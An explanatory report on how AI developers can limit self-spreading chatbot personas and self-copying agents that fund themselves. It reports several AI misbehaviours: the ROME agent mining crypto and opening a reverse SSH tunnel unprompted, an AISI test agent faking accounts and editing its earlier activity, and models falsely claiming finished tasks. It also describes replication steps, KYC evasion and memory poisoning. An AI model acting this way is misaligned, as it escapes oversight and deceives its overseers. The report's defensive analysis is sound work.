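# How AI developers can limit self-spreading personas and agents that acquire their own resources

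## What spreads, and what it would need to support itself

A self-spreading persona is an AI chatbot character whose text leads people to start the same character in other conversations. A self-copying agent is a program that uses an AI model and sets up copies of itself on other computers. Both depend on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which has learned from vast amounts of text to write plausible continuations. The model provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The model's weights, a file of numbers that can take up a terabyte, store what it has learned. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and somebody has to pay for it.

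Both kinds of copying work by spreading text and don't require moving the model's weights. Text costs almost nothing to store, and nobody can recall it once it is out. The harm from personas so far has fallen on users, who come away with false beliefs and in some cases suffer a breakdown. Agents are mostly a future concern. A copy that earned money and rented its own computers would have no owner who could simply switch it off. Providers therefore have to ask whether any countermeasure keeps an agent from getting its own money and computing power, or whether the same activity continues with another company's model.

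### Personas that people pass on

Most later discussion of these personas starts from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the web forum LessWrong. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were writing to people who had become psychotic while using them. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit, by hand in case an AI tool distorted the record. Typically, a user announced that a persona had "awakened" in their chatbot and then let it write more and more of their posts, while psychosis was the exception. The personas' writing shared several themes, especially spirals and recursion, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

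She found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and then a sharp increase at the start of April. Nearly every case started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used in ChatGPT, but most large models could keep a persona going once it existed.

Two kinds of text carry the personas. A seed is a short, shared prompt that brings out a certain kind of persona in a new conversation. Most seeds in Lopez's collection combine a character sketch with a jailbreak (wording meant to get a model past its trained limits), often in odd pseudocode. She tried a few on GPT-5, which enthusiasts considered less responsive, and about half worked. A spore is a longer text that describes one persona so that it can restart in another conversation or model. Most people made spores for their own use. Some published them widely, and people shared guides that took non-technical users through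 the steps.

By about June 2025, many of these user-persona pairs had a project. Some wrote and tested new seeds. Others opened a subreddit, a Discord server or a website where people shared seeds and spores and relayed messages between personas. Pairs also campaigned for AI rights and wrote long manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to get into the training data of later models. In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, an encoding that people cannot read at sight, and Lopez presumes that the users relaying the messages no longer knew what they said. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a few days.

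Providers should be cautious about relying on this evidence, because everyone in the sample chose to post in public, which is itself one of the behaviours Lopez reports. Her method was much more likely to find users who evangelised than those who kept a persona to themselves. Nobody can estimate from this sample what share of users ever met a persona, or what share of those came to harm. She lists predictors (psychedelics and heavy cannabis use; mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury; an interest in mysticism) but has no comparison group. She also saw few full transcripts, so in most cases it is unclear whether the user or the model first raised the idea of awakening.

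Beliefs like those in Lopez's posts also form in private conversations, and the model's replies sometimes strengthen them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient, sacred or tormented. One user presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the idea. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. These cases don't show how common such beliefs are, and a user who holds one may not pass anything on.

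### The dispute over the word "parasite"

Lopez treats the bond between user and persona as a symbiosis and calls it parasitism when it harms the user, whether or not the persona intends harm. She thinks most cases fit this definition, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs. She also takes seriously the possibilities that the personas are something like friends with understandable wants, or that they are preparing the ground for a takeover by later models, but she thinks unplanned parasitism is the most likely explanation.

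The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the essay barely covers what the users believe. Someone who thinks a persona is a sentient being in a precarious position may regard posting its messages as humanitarian aid. If the belief is false, the aid is misguided altruism, which fits poorly with the parasite analogy because hosts do not usually choose to help their parasites. The commenter compares the essay to a study of Christianity that treats scripture as an infectious style of text without mentioning that Christians believe it is true.

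Lopez answered that the user's consent and good motives do not settle the matter, since an ant infected with the Cordyceps fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. She granted that some cases are just unusual friendships and not unhealthy. But they follow the same pattern as the harmful ones, and she thinks many users act partly from altruism and partly from an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot gave them. Another commenter thought it more likely that the chatbot increased a self-importance they already had.

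Motive and effect are separate questions, so both sides could be right about the same user. Motive still matters in practice, because people who believe they are protecting someone have a reason to save the spore and look for another model when a provider blocks the first one.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), a follow-up essay, works out what the parasite analogy would predict if it were sound. It treats the pattern of information held in both people and models as the parasite, and the persona as a symptom. A gentle, sincere persona is therefore no evidence that the pattern is harmless, because the gentleness may be what gets it copied. The essay expects the harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship should become milder, because it needs a user who can function. One that spreads through public posting can do more damage, and one that spreads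 through training data can do more still, since the user only has to upload the text once. The essay also predicts that different routes will produce distinct strains, and that personas will evade detection within months of any crackdown. If the phenomenon still looks uniform by late 2026, the essay would count that as evidence against strong selection.

The essay lists its own weak points, including that such patterns recombine freely and that developers can change the whole environment in which they spread. A commenter went further and attributed the behaviour to training, arguing that GPT-4o had learned that vaguely spiritual text pleased certain users, and that new cases stopped appearing at scale once the model was gone. A related suggestion from the discussion of Lopez's essay is that seeds work like prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. On that view, a seed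 carries little information and triggers something already latent in the model. Filtering text should work if the seed holds most of what makes the persona, but retraining the model should do more if the model holds it.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how a framework of ideas spreads. A person and a chatbot develop it together, the person publishes it, and people in a similar state take it up and reinforce it. Eventually it enters the material that both people and models draw from. This account fits helpful, harmless and harmful cases equally well, but it gives no way to tell them apart.

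### Agents that copy their own files

A self-copying agent can spread without persuading a reader. It runs on an agent framework, a program that lets a language model use tools, keep files and act over long periods. The best-known framework is OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger built in November 2025. According to Malay Mail's *OpenClaw’s AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026), users download it, connect it to a model such as Claude or ChatGPT and talk to it through WhatsApp or Telegram. It can read and write files, run commands and use a browser, including to buy things. It also runs in the background and checks for tasks at intervals, as UNU's *the lobster in the machine* explains, so it keeps acting while its owner sleeps.

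OpenClaw agents differ from one another mainly in their identity files, the small text files that give each agent a name, character, rules and memories. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the Bau Lab research group's guide to its own agents, a set of these files in each agent's workspace defines its behaviour.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, published in March 2026 by the LessWrong writer eggsyntax, points out that such an agent has to carry very little when it copies itself. Its identity files total about 50 kilobytes. Even allowing generously for logs and to-do lists, the whole package is about a millionth of the size of a large model's weights and uploads in about a second. The agent doesn't need to carry anything else, because the framework is in a public code repository and the model runs on the provider's servers, where anyone can pay to use it.

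In the essay's harmless example, Alice sets up an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a virtual server, connects to it, downloads OpenClaw, copies its identity files across and starts the program. Two BobClaws are now running with the same character and aims. Alice asked for this, pays for both and can delete either.

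In eggsyntax's account, the trouble starts when the human is no longer in control, perhaps through inattention or because the copy runs on a network that no single company can shut down. Copies also edit their own files. Some edits will make an agent better at lasting and spreading, and those versions will become more common whether or not anyone intended it. eggsyntax expects harms like those of computer viruses: scams, spam and wasted computing. In reply to a comment, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from this source during 2026 below 20 per cent. eggsyntax later acknowledged that RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, had already described the same case.

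One reader disliked the name because "personality" invites confusion with personas, and preferred "scaffolded system" for a model together with its tools, prompts and memory. Another reader, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, argued that the agent needs a leading model with a long context to be of any use, which is expensive, and said that in practice it kept stopping to ask for permission. That was one user's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026, but the point about cost applies to any agent that has to buy its inference.

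Ideas can also spread between agents without a human passing them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents on a shared project and instructed one to spread an ideology by private message. Other agents sometimes adopted it, wrote it into their memory files and urged the rest to adopt it too. Harmful ideologies spread less well than benign ones, and the researchers rate the risk as "real but currently limited". When they used an automated search to find prompts that spread, the results kept drifting towards consciousness, resonance, echoes and persistence, much the same vocabulary that Lopez's personas use. A persona that now needs a person to paste it could therefore end up in an agent's identity files.

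### Four stages of independence

How far a copy can get without people depends on who supplies its accounts, money and model. The possibilities fall into four stages of independence.

| Stage | How copies come about | What this requires | Who pays for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People copy the text | A willing reader, and a model that will play the persona | The user or the provider |
| 2 | An agent copies it using its owner's accounts | A tool-using agent with working logins | The owner |
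| 3 | An agent pays for its own inference and hosting | Income that covers costs, a means of holding and spending it, and sellers who accept it | The agent |
| 4 | An agent runs a model itself on machines it controls | Model weights, suitable hardware and the skill to run them | Nobody sells it inference; it needs machines and power instead |

A persona spreading among users is at stage 1 and has gained no money or machines. Each of its conversations runs on a provider's computers at someone else's expense and ends when that person or the provider stops it. More users would mean more such conversations, but the persona would still have no resources of its own. To reach stage 3, a persona needs new abilities as well as more copies. It would have to be part of an agent that can find and complete paid work, keep the proceeds, keep its accounts open and spend less than it earns. A single agent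 could do all this without copying itself. People can also supply what is missing; eggsyntax notes that humans may help at any point, for money or out of conviction, and cites Automaton, a project to release self-copying agents.

BobClaw is at stage 2. Some hosts offer free servers, and an owner may have left a credit card number where the agent can get it, so a copy can run for a while without earning any money. Cancelling the card and the logins cuts off most of this support.

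For the upper stages the fullest definition comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They mean a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces with no need for continuing human participation. It has four properties, which fall at different points on the stages:

- Operational independence means that the system carries out tasks and uses tools without a human overseeing it in real time. Agents have this at stage 2, as BobClaw's night of work illustrates.
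- Resource autonomy means that it can acquire, manage and spend enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. This is what separates stage 3 from stage 2.
- Persistence means that it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single party can easily shut it down. A stage 2 agent has the technical half of this, but its copies all hang on one owner's accounts. At stage 3 it can spread across several hosts that it pays itself, and at stage 4 it no longer needs a model provider either.
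- Adaptive capability means that it changes its tactics, tools or code when conditions change. No one stage requires it. An agent can rewrite its own files at stage 2, but it is unlikely to stay at stage 3 for long without this property, because platforms close accounts and sources of income dry up.

A persona at stage 1 has none of the four.

Qu and colleagues use a different four-level ladder, in which an agent funds itself before it copies itself. BobClaw shows that copying can come first if someone else pays. Their ladder also has no separate step for an agent running its own model. That step matters a lot to a provider, because a stage 3 agent is still some company's customer.

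An agent reaches stage 3 when it breaks even, meaning that its income covers its inference and hosting costs. Qu and colleagues also count spending on outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whether current agents can break even is unsettled, and two versions of the same paper differ on it. In a copy dated 16 March 2026, Qu and colleagues read the benchmarks as showing that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the copy dated 13 April, they emphasise a 2025 result in which a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance projects. That result is old for this field, and the more favourable reading is based on isolated tasks. Neither copy presents an agent that has covered its costs over a long period of ordinary work.

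Partial examples exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. The wallets are self-custodied, which means that whoever holds the key controls the funds and no company can freeze the wallet itself. Qu and colleagues consider such systems fragile because most depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty coins. The evidence for stage 4 comes from controlled tests. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports on agents that broke into weakly defended machines and started an openly available model there. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found end-to-end replication in simplified evaluations.

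### What a provider controls

A provider holds the weights of its own models, so it can retrain or withdraw a model. It runs the product memory, the notes a chatbot keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. It opens and closes accounts, and it can ask who is paying because it bills its customers. It can also inspect traffic, meaning the requests and answers that pass through its servers, including those that arrive through the API (the interface other programs use to reach the model).

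A provider cannot control text that people have saved. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the seeds stayed online, although *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) notes that pasting an old conversation into a different model does not reliably bring back the same persona. A provider also has no control over a framework that someone runs on their own machine. An OpenClaw agent keeps its memories in files on its owner's disk, so switching off a chatbot's memory feature does not affect them. The provider sees those memories only when the framework includes them in a request. Open-weight models have published trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them, and none of the provider's controls apply after release.

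Some of the activity that these limits block continues with another model, provider, host or means of payment, and that share is called displacement. An agent's owner, or the agent itself, can switch the framework to a different model. In spring 2026, eggsyntax thought there were still few suitable models to switch to, because open-weight models did poorly on long tasks and only a few companies sold models that were good enough. Those companies could therefore do a great deal by acting together, but eggsyntax expected their advantage to shrink as more capable models became openly available.

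## Measuring spread and self-support separately

Spread and self-support can occur without each other, and different measures work against each. A filter that stops people from pasting a seed does not affect an agent's income, and an identity check on the billing page won't stop a persona that runs in other people's accounts. Before choosing a measure, a provider needs to know how many new copies each copy leads to and how much of its own running cost a copy can cover.

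### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one sick person infects. For personas and agents it is the average number of new working copies that one copy causes:

reproduction number = exposures per copy × chance that an exposure yields a working copy

For a persona, an exposure occurs when a person with access to a chatbot reads the persona's seed or spore. For an agent, an exposure is an attempt to set up a copy on another machine.

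Suppose each copy of a persona reaches 5 people, and each of them has a 0.3 chance of starting a working copy. The reproduction number is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so 100 copies cause 150 new ones, those cause 225, and the tenth round brings almost 5,800. If the provider adds a filter that stops 40 per cent of the exposures, each copy reaches only 3 people. The reproduction number falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the tenth round brings about 35 new copies. The filter misses most exposures but still ends the spread, because the number is below 1. To achieve this, a filter has to stop more than 1 − 1/R of exposures, where R is the reproduction number without the filter. That threshold is a third when R is 1.5 and two thirds when R is 3.

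Displacement can undo this. If a quarter of the people whom the filter stops take the same text to another company's chatbot, and it works equally well there, each copy has 3.5 effective exposures and the number rises to 1.05, so the persona slowly spreads again. The provider with the filter would still measure 0.9 on its own service and could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

The number also changes over time, because people go on to copy the versions that get past a filter. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* compared this to antibiotic resistance and argued against any step that reduces the number of self-copying agents without eliminating them. eggsyntax agreed, provided that the agents are already mutating and competing. For personas the advice seems too strict, because fewer copies harm fewer users even if some survive. But a provider should repeat the measurement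 after a filter has been running for a while.

Exposures are hard for a provider to count because they happen on Reddit, on Discord and in private messages. The chance per exposure is easier to measure. A provider can collect seeds, paste them into its own models and see how many produce the persona, as Lopez did informally with GPT-5, though it has to decide what counts as a working copy.

*Persona self-replication experiment* tested whether a persona could produce its own successor. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained a version of GPT-4o to support it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified the data for training a successor on ordinary GPT-4o. The researchers showed the original persona 50 pairs of answers, each with one of its own and one of the successor's, and asked it to pick its own. It was right 58 per cent of the time, which is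 statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When the successor ran without the persona's prompt, the original was right 98 per cent of the time, so much of the likeness still depended on the prompt.

The judge in that test was not very reliable. When the persona had to choose between its own answers and those of ordinary GPT-4o under the same prompt, it picked its own only 22 per cent of the time. It could tell the two apart but misidentified which was its own. The test also measures resemblance rather than spread, and a copy that sounds right but never gets a user to pass it on produces no further copies. To measure the reproduction number, a provider has to follow copies at least until they produce their own first copies.

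### The break-even point

An agent that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, reads 5 million tokens a day and writes half a million must earn $31 a day, or about $930 a month, to break even. (A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word.) Anthropic's list price for the model is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the agent pays $20 a day for input and $10 for output. The remaining $1 is an assumed price for a small server.

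Input makes up most of the bill because agents repeatedly reread their own files. An OpenClaw agent wakes about every 30 minutes, according to Bau Lab, and the framework includes some of the agent's files in the model's input at every turn. If the agent reads all 50 kilobytes of its identity files each time it wakes, it uses roughly 12,500 tokens per wake-up. At 48 wake-ups a day, that costs $2.40 a day before the agent does any work. Discounts for repeated input would lower this cost.

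Inference accounts for $30 of the $31 and the server for at most $1, so the company that sells the model controls nearly all of the agent's costs.

How much agents can earn is much less certain. eggsyntax lists prediction markets, gig work, job applications, newly issued crypto tokens, entertainment, donations and scams, and reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed. Hype makes the successes hard to verify, since advice on how to make money with OpenClaw is itself being sold. An agent can charge less than human workers, but it can't charge less than its own costs for long. Suppose a job pays $20, the agent finishes it and gets paid one time in ten, and each attempt uses $3 of inference. The agent then earns an average of $2 per attempt and loses $1, so taking on more jobs increases its losses.

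The break-even point also depends on which model the agent uses. At half the token price, the same agent would need $16 a day instead of $31, though a weaker model would probably finish fewer jobs. If a provider cuts off an agent, the agent may therefore switch to a cheaper model and come closer to supporting itself, or switch to one with which it can't earn anything. The provider has to test the agent on other companies' models and open-weight models, as well as its own, to find out which would happen.

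### Why cheap copying favours short lives

Spread and self-support interact through runway, the time until an agent's money is gone. The commenter who raised antibiotic resistance also gave the example of a parent agent that holds one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, which the commenter values at about 500 million tokens of inference. The parent can give the whole sum to one copy or split it among 100 copies, with 5 million tokens each. At the rate of use in the example above, the single copy could run for about three months, while each of the 100 would last less than a day.

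The commenter nevertheless expects agents to split the money among copies, because copying costs almost nothing and present agents are bad at holding on to what they have. If a single copy holds all the money and someone tricks it out of its wallet, the line ends, whereas if 100 copies share the money, 99 would carry on after one such theft. The commenter thinks self-copying agents will be strongly r-selected, biologists' term for species that produce many offspring and invest little in each.

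A rough calculation supports this. If each small copy has a 1 per cent chance of finding an income before its tokens run out, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is about 63 per cent. The single copy would need a 63 per cent chance to do as well, and three extra months may not give it that.

The copies' chances are not fully independent, though, because they share the same files and usually the same model. A trick that empties one wallet may empty them all, and a provider that recognises one copy may recognise the rest. Measures aimed at something all the copies share should therefore do more than closing accounts one at a time. Average survival time is also misleading when most copies fail quickly. If ninety-nine copies stop running within a day and one earns enough to cover its own costs, the average is low, but the surviving copy is the provider's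 real problem. The provider should instead record the share of copies that break even before their starting money runs out.

### What RepliBench tested

The main public tests of these abilities are in AISI's *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. AISI worked out what a model would need in order to copy itself across the internet and arrived at four abilities: obtaining its own weights, obtaining resources (money or computing power), setting itself up on new machines, and persisting there without coming back under human control. It then split these into 20 families of tasks, mostly with simulated versions of outside services:

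- For resources, one family asks the agent to sign up for an Amazon Web Services account, with simulated email and text-message verification. Another asks it to fool a simple know-your-customer check (KYC) with a generated selfie and a matching fake identity card.
- For weights, the agent has to move a model's weight files to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- For setting up on new machines, it has to deploy a copy, with weights, that can then do the same again.
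- For persistence, it has to build a system for controlling a network of machines.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions, it reached that level on 9. This standard is generous, because a model can meet it with about a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt, if the attempts are independent. That may be enough for renting a server, where an agent can try again, but repeated failures at an identity check are likely to get it noticed.

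The models did well where the interface was clear. They navigated the websites of companies that rent out computers, chose machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the KYC test. Many drew crude identity cards with a basic graphics library, and AISI expected scores to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the test. At the time, a model acting without a person's help could probably have spent cryptocurrency but not opened a bank account.

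The models may have been able to do some of the tasks they failed. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, refuse after noticing that the environment was a simulation, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. A provider that runs similar tests should read the transcripts as well as the scores.

Most of RepliBench concerns models that copy their own weights. Agents like BobClaw are what eggsyntax's essay cites as "API only". They can skip the tasks on obtaining weights, which are one of the largest obstacles. Setting up on a new machine is also easier for them, since they only have to install a framework and a few text files, while RepliBench's recursive test requires each copy to run a model. The low scores for setting up on new machines therefore probably understate what an API-only agent could do. A former AISI researcher commented under eggsyntax's essay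 that the team had analysed this case internally but published little about it.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to set themselves up on new machines and keep their access.

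Even so, AISI considered real-world success unlikely, because an agent would have to complete several of these steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

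These scores are from the third quarter of 2025, and no newer ones seem to be public, so they are a poor guide to the models of autumn 2026. Other researchers have since had agents hack machines and install open-weight models on them in a single run, but those tests did not require the agents to earn anything. The most useful missing result for an API-only agent is a long trial in which it pays for its own inference from its earnings.

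### Whether agents try

Ability tests don't measure an agent's propensity, which is how often it attempts something it could do. The best-known evidence about agents acquiring resources comes from ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for coins, and some looked like attempts to probe the internal network.

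The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred irregularly across several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. In one case, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer bypass filters on incoming traffic. The prompts included no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

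The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent by rewarding successful results, which would mean the agent took resources because they are useful for many ends. The logs described in the paper are also consistent with the agent reproducing commands from its training text, with no use for the coins. The paper's description omits how many episodes involved mining, what the mining earned and who could have spent it. ROME ran on its developer's machines at its developer's expense, so it never came close to paying for itself. The incident does show that an agent can start acquiring something of monetary value without being instructed to, and that a network traffic alarm caught this when the training metrics had not. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the team responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training.

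Axios also mentions an OpenClaw agent that decided, unprompted, to look for a job. A provider can't tell from anecdotes like these how often such things happen, because that requires counting all the runs, including the uneventful ones.

AISI has published such a count for a different kind of misbehaviour. It ran 122 cybersecurity tests on seven models with open internet access in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. In ten of the tests, about 8 per cent, agents took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried over 34.5 hours to get malicious code into a public software project, created several fake accounts to vouch for it, and edited its earlier activity when someone became suspicious.

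Maintaining false identities for a day and a half is part of what persistence would require, but AISI was still paying for the agent's inference. The models also ran without the safeguards of the commercial products, so the 8 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary customers. It also averages over models that behaved very differently.

Testers disagree about whether models are limited more by ability or by inclination. In 2025, AISI suggested that ability was the main limit, because experiments had already shown models trying to escape oversight under some conditions. The OpenClaw user who found his agent too passive argued the opposite in the discussion of eggsyntax's essay. He thought a leading model was clever enough to sustain itself but not inclined to, so someone who deliberately set up such an agent would fail. He expected the situation to be different for open-weight models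 with their safety training removed. ROME and the AISI incident are evidence against relying on models' reluctance, though neither involved an ordinary product.

Measuring propensity in realistic conditions has its own risks. A model may notice that it is in a simulation and behave better than usual, and it may harm real people if it is tested on the open internet. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing only after it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

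### Five evaluations and what should follow from them

Providers' own rules may not require any of these measurements. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter tier of safeguards. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that tier.

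eggsyntax proposes five evaluations for agents built on leading models. Two of them refer to Moltbunker, a project that advertises a network where agents can run and copy themselves without a central operator. eggsyntax suspects that it is a crypto scam but expects a working equivalent before long. The essay doesn't set pass marks, so the results and responses in this table are suggestions for a provider that wants to decide in advance.

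| Evaluation | Result that calls for action | Class of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent build hosting that is hard to shut down? | The service keeps running after one host closes its servers | Plans with hosts and other providers for removing copies |
| Given such hosting, can it open an account, fund it and start itself there? | It succeeds without a person's help | Identity and payment checks |
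| Can it keep itself running for about a week? | Its income over the week covers its costs | Monitoring of API traffic for agents without an accountable owner, and closing their accounts |
| How often does it try, across a range of personalities? | It tries under ordinary personalities that don't ask for it | Retraining the model, or withdrawing it |
| Can it make further copies, and does it? | Each copy causes more than one working copy | Detection of copied identity files, and limits on linked accounts |

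The week-long test doesn't currently measure self-support. A week costs $217 at $31 a day, so an agent that starts with $300 can pass without earning anything. The tester should start the agent with less than $217 or record its income and spending separately.

The propensity test needs many runs. If an agent never tries to keep itself going in 300 runs, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs). With 100,000 agents in use, that could mean up to 1,000 attempts. It also matters which personalities make the attempts. If only characters written to seek survival do, retraining the model for everyone is costly, and the provider would do better to act against the accounts that run those characters.

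All five evaluations concern agents, so personas that spread through people need a separate test. Trying the same seed texts on several companies' models would help a provider choose between retraining its own model and filtering the text. Either response is reasonable when a persona's reproduction number is above 1, even if the persona can't earn money.

For agents, the urgency of the response depends on both measurements. If copies multiply but don't earn enough to cover their costs, somebody else is paying, and 100 copies at $31 a day each cost that person $3,100 a day. Spending limits and a warning to the account holder may be enough. If an agent breaks even but doesn't copy itself, the provider should investigate that one account and whoever is behind it. If copies both multiply and break even, no owner's budget limits their number. The provider should then be ready to cut off their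 inference and alert other model companies at the same time, before the copies can spend their savings elsewhere.

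## Limiting what assistants and agents remember

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a persona returns in a later conversation with the same name and shared history, some program has stored text about it and put that text into the model's input. Whoever runs that program can limit what it stores.

### How a persona returns

In a consumer chatbot, a persona comes back in four steps:

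1. During a conversation, the user and the model settle on a name, a manner of speaking and a story about what the persona is.
2. The product saves some of this as a memory, or simply keeps the conversation.
3. When the user starts a new conversation, the product picks out stored text that looks relevant and adds it to the model's input.
4. The model continues in character, and the new conversation becomes material for further memories.

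A persona can carry over into a new chat without the user pasting a seed or a spore. ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations since 10 April 2025, according to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. Lopez dates the sharp increase in persona cases to the start of that month, so the feature probably didn't cause the increase, though it may have helped personas to last.

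Agent frameworks reload the text more directly. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent's character is in a file called SOUL.md and its working rules are in AGENTS.md, and that the framework loads both at every start. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that could edit all these files, including their own operating instructions. Before shortening a long conversation, the framework also prompts the agent to save important information. A persona that gets into SOUL.md is therefore loaded at every start, whether or not it is relevant to the task, and the agent can add to its description.

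### What the products keep and delete

This table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's Gemini privacy hub (2026).

| Product | What it keeps | What the user can see | What deleting a chat leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, library files, content from connected apps | A summary that may omit details, and a list of sources under some answers | Any separate memory that ChatGPT saved from the chat |
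| Claude | Short files on individual topics; past chats, which paying users can have Claude search | Every topic file, with the option to edit it | Any memory that Claude saved from the chat |
| Gemini | Standing instructions, past chats and insights drawn from them, content from connected apps | A summary that the user can edit | Standing instructions, and chats that human reviewers have already read |

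Anthropic introduced Claude's topic files on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). The older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, rewrites a single summary every 24 hours and drops deleted conversations from it. With the new version, a user who deletes the chat in which a persona appeared also has to delete the memory, but can find it in a list.

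People other than the user can see some of what an assistant stores. The owner of a business account can't open a member's Claude memories in the settings, but the organisation's data exports include them. Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to these memories, so an investigator who found a persona's description in an export couldn't tell from the log when it was added. Google's reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before review and keeps them for up to three years.

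### What may be written

The simplest limit is a list of subjects that the product won't store information about. By default, Claude saves nothing about health, religious beliefs or politics, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude never stores anything that breaks the company's usage policy. Gemini also doesn't save information that Google's systems flag as a possible violation, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

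These rules make some users repeat themselves. In Anthropic's example, someone with a gluten allergy who hasn't opted in must mention it again whenever they want recipes. The rules would also probably catch few personas, because a name, a poetic style and a shared project look like the ordinary preferences that memory is meant to hold. A provider could go further and refuse to store any character for the assistant, but people would then lose their regular language tutor or the narrator of a long story.

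Another option is to screen each memory for signs of manipulation. Most of the evidence comes from research on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful text in an assistant's memory. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks about facts buried in long chat histories. For each question, Karunanidhi added three false memories, written in a single pass without optimisation. One, for example, gave the wrong number of Spotify playlists. The false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the store and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85 to 30 per cent.

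Aegis's filter refused none of the 360, although it caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions in a separate test and wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent of harmless texts containing suspicious words. A false statement in plain language contains nothing suspicious, so a filter would need the right answer to reject it.

A saved memory that "the assistant has awakened" is similar to a playlist count, but its wording is easier to recognise, so a provider could screen for it. Such a screen would also block notes for a novel about a conscious machine, and users could get around it by rewording the claim.

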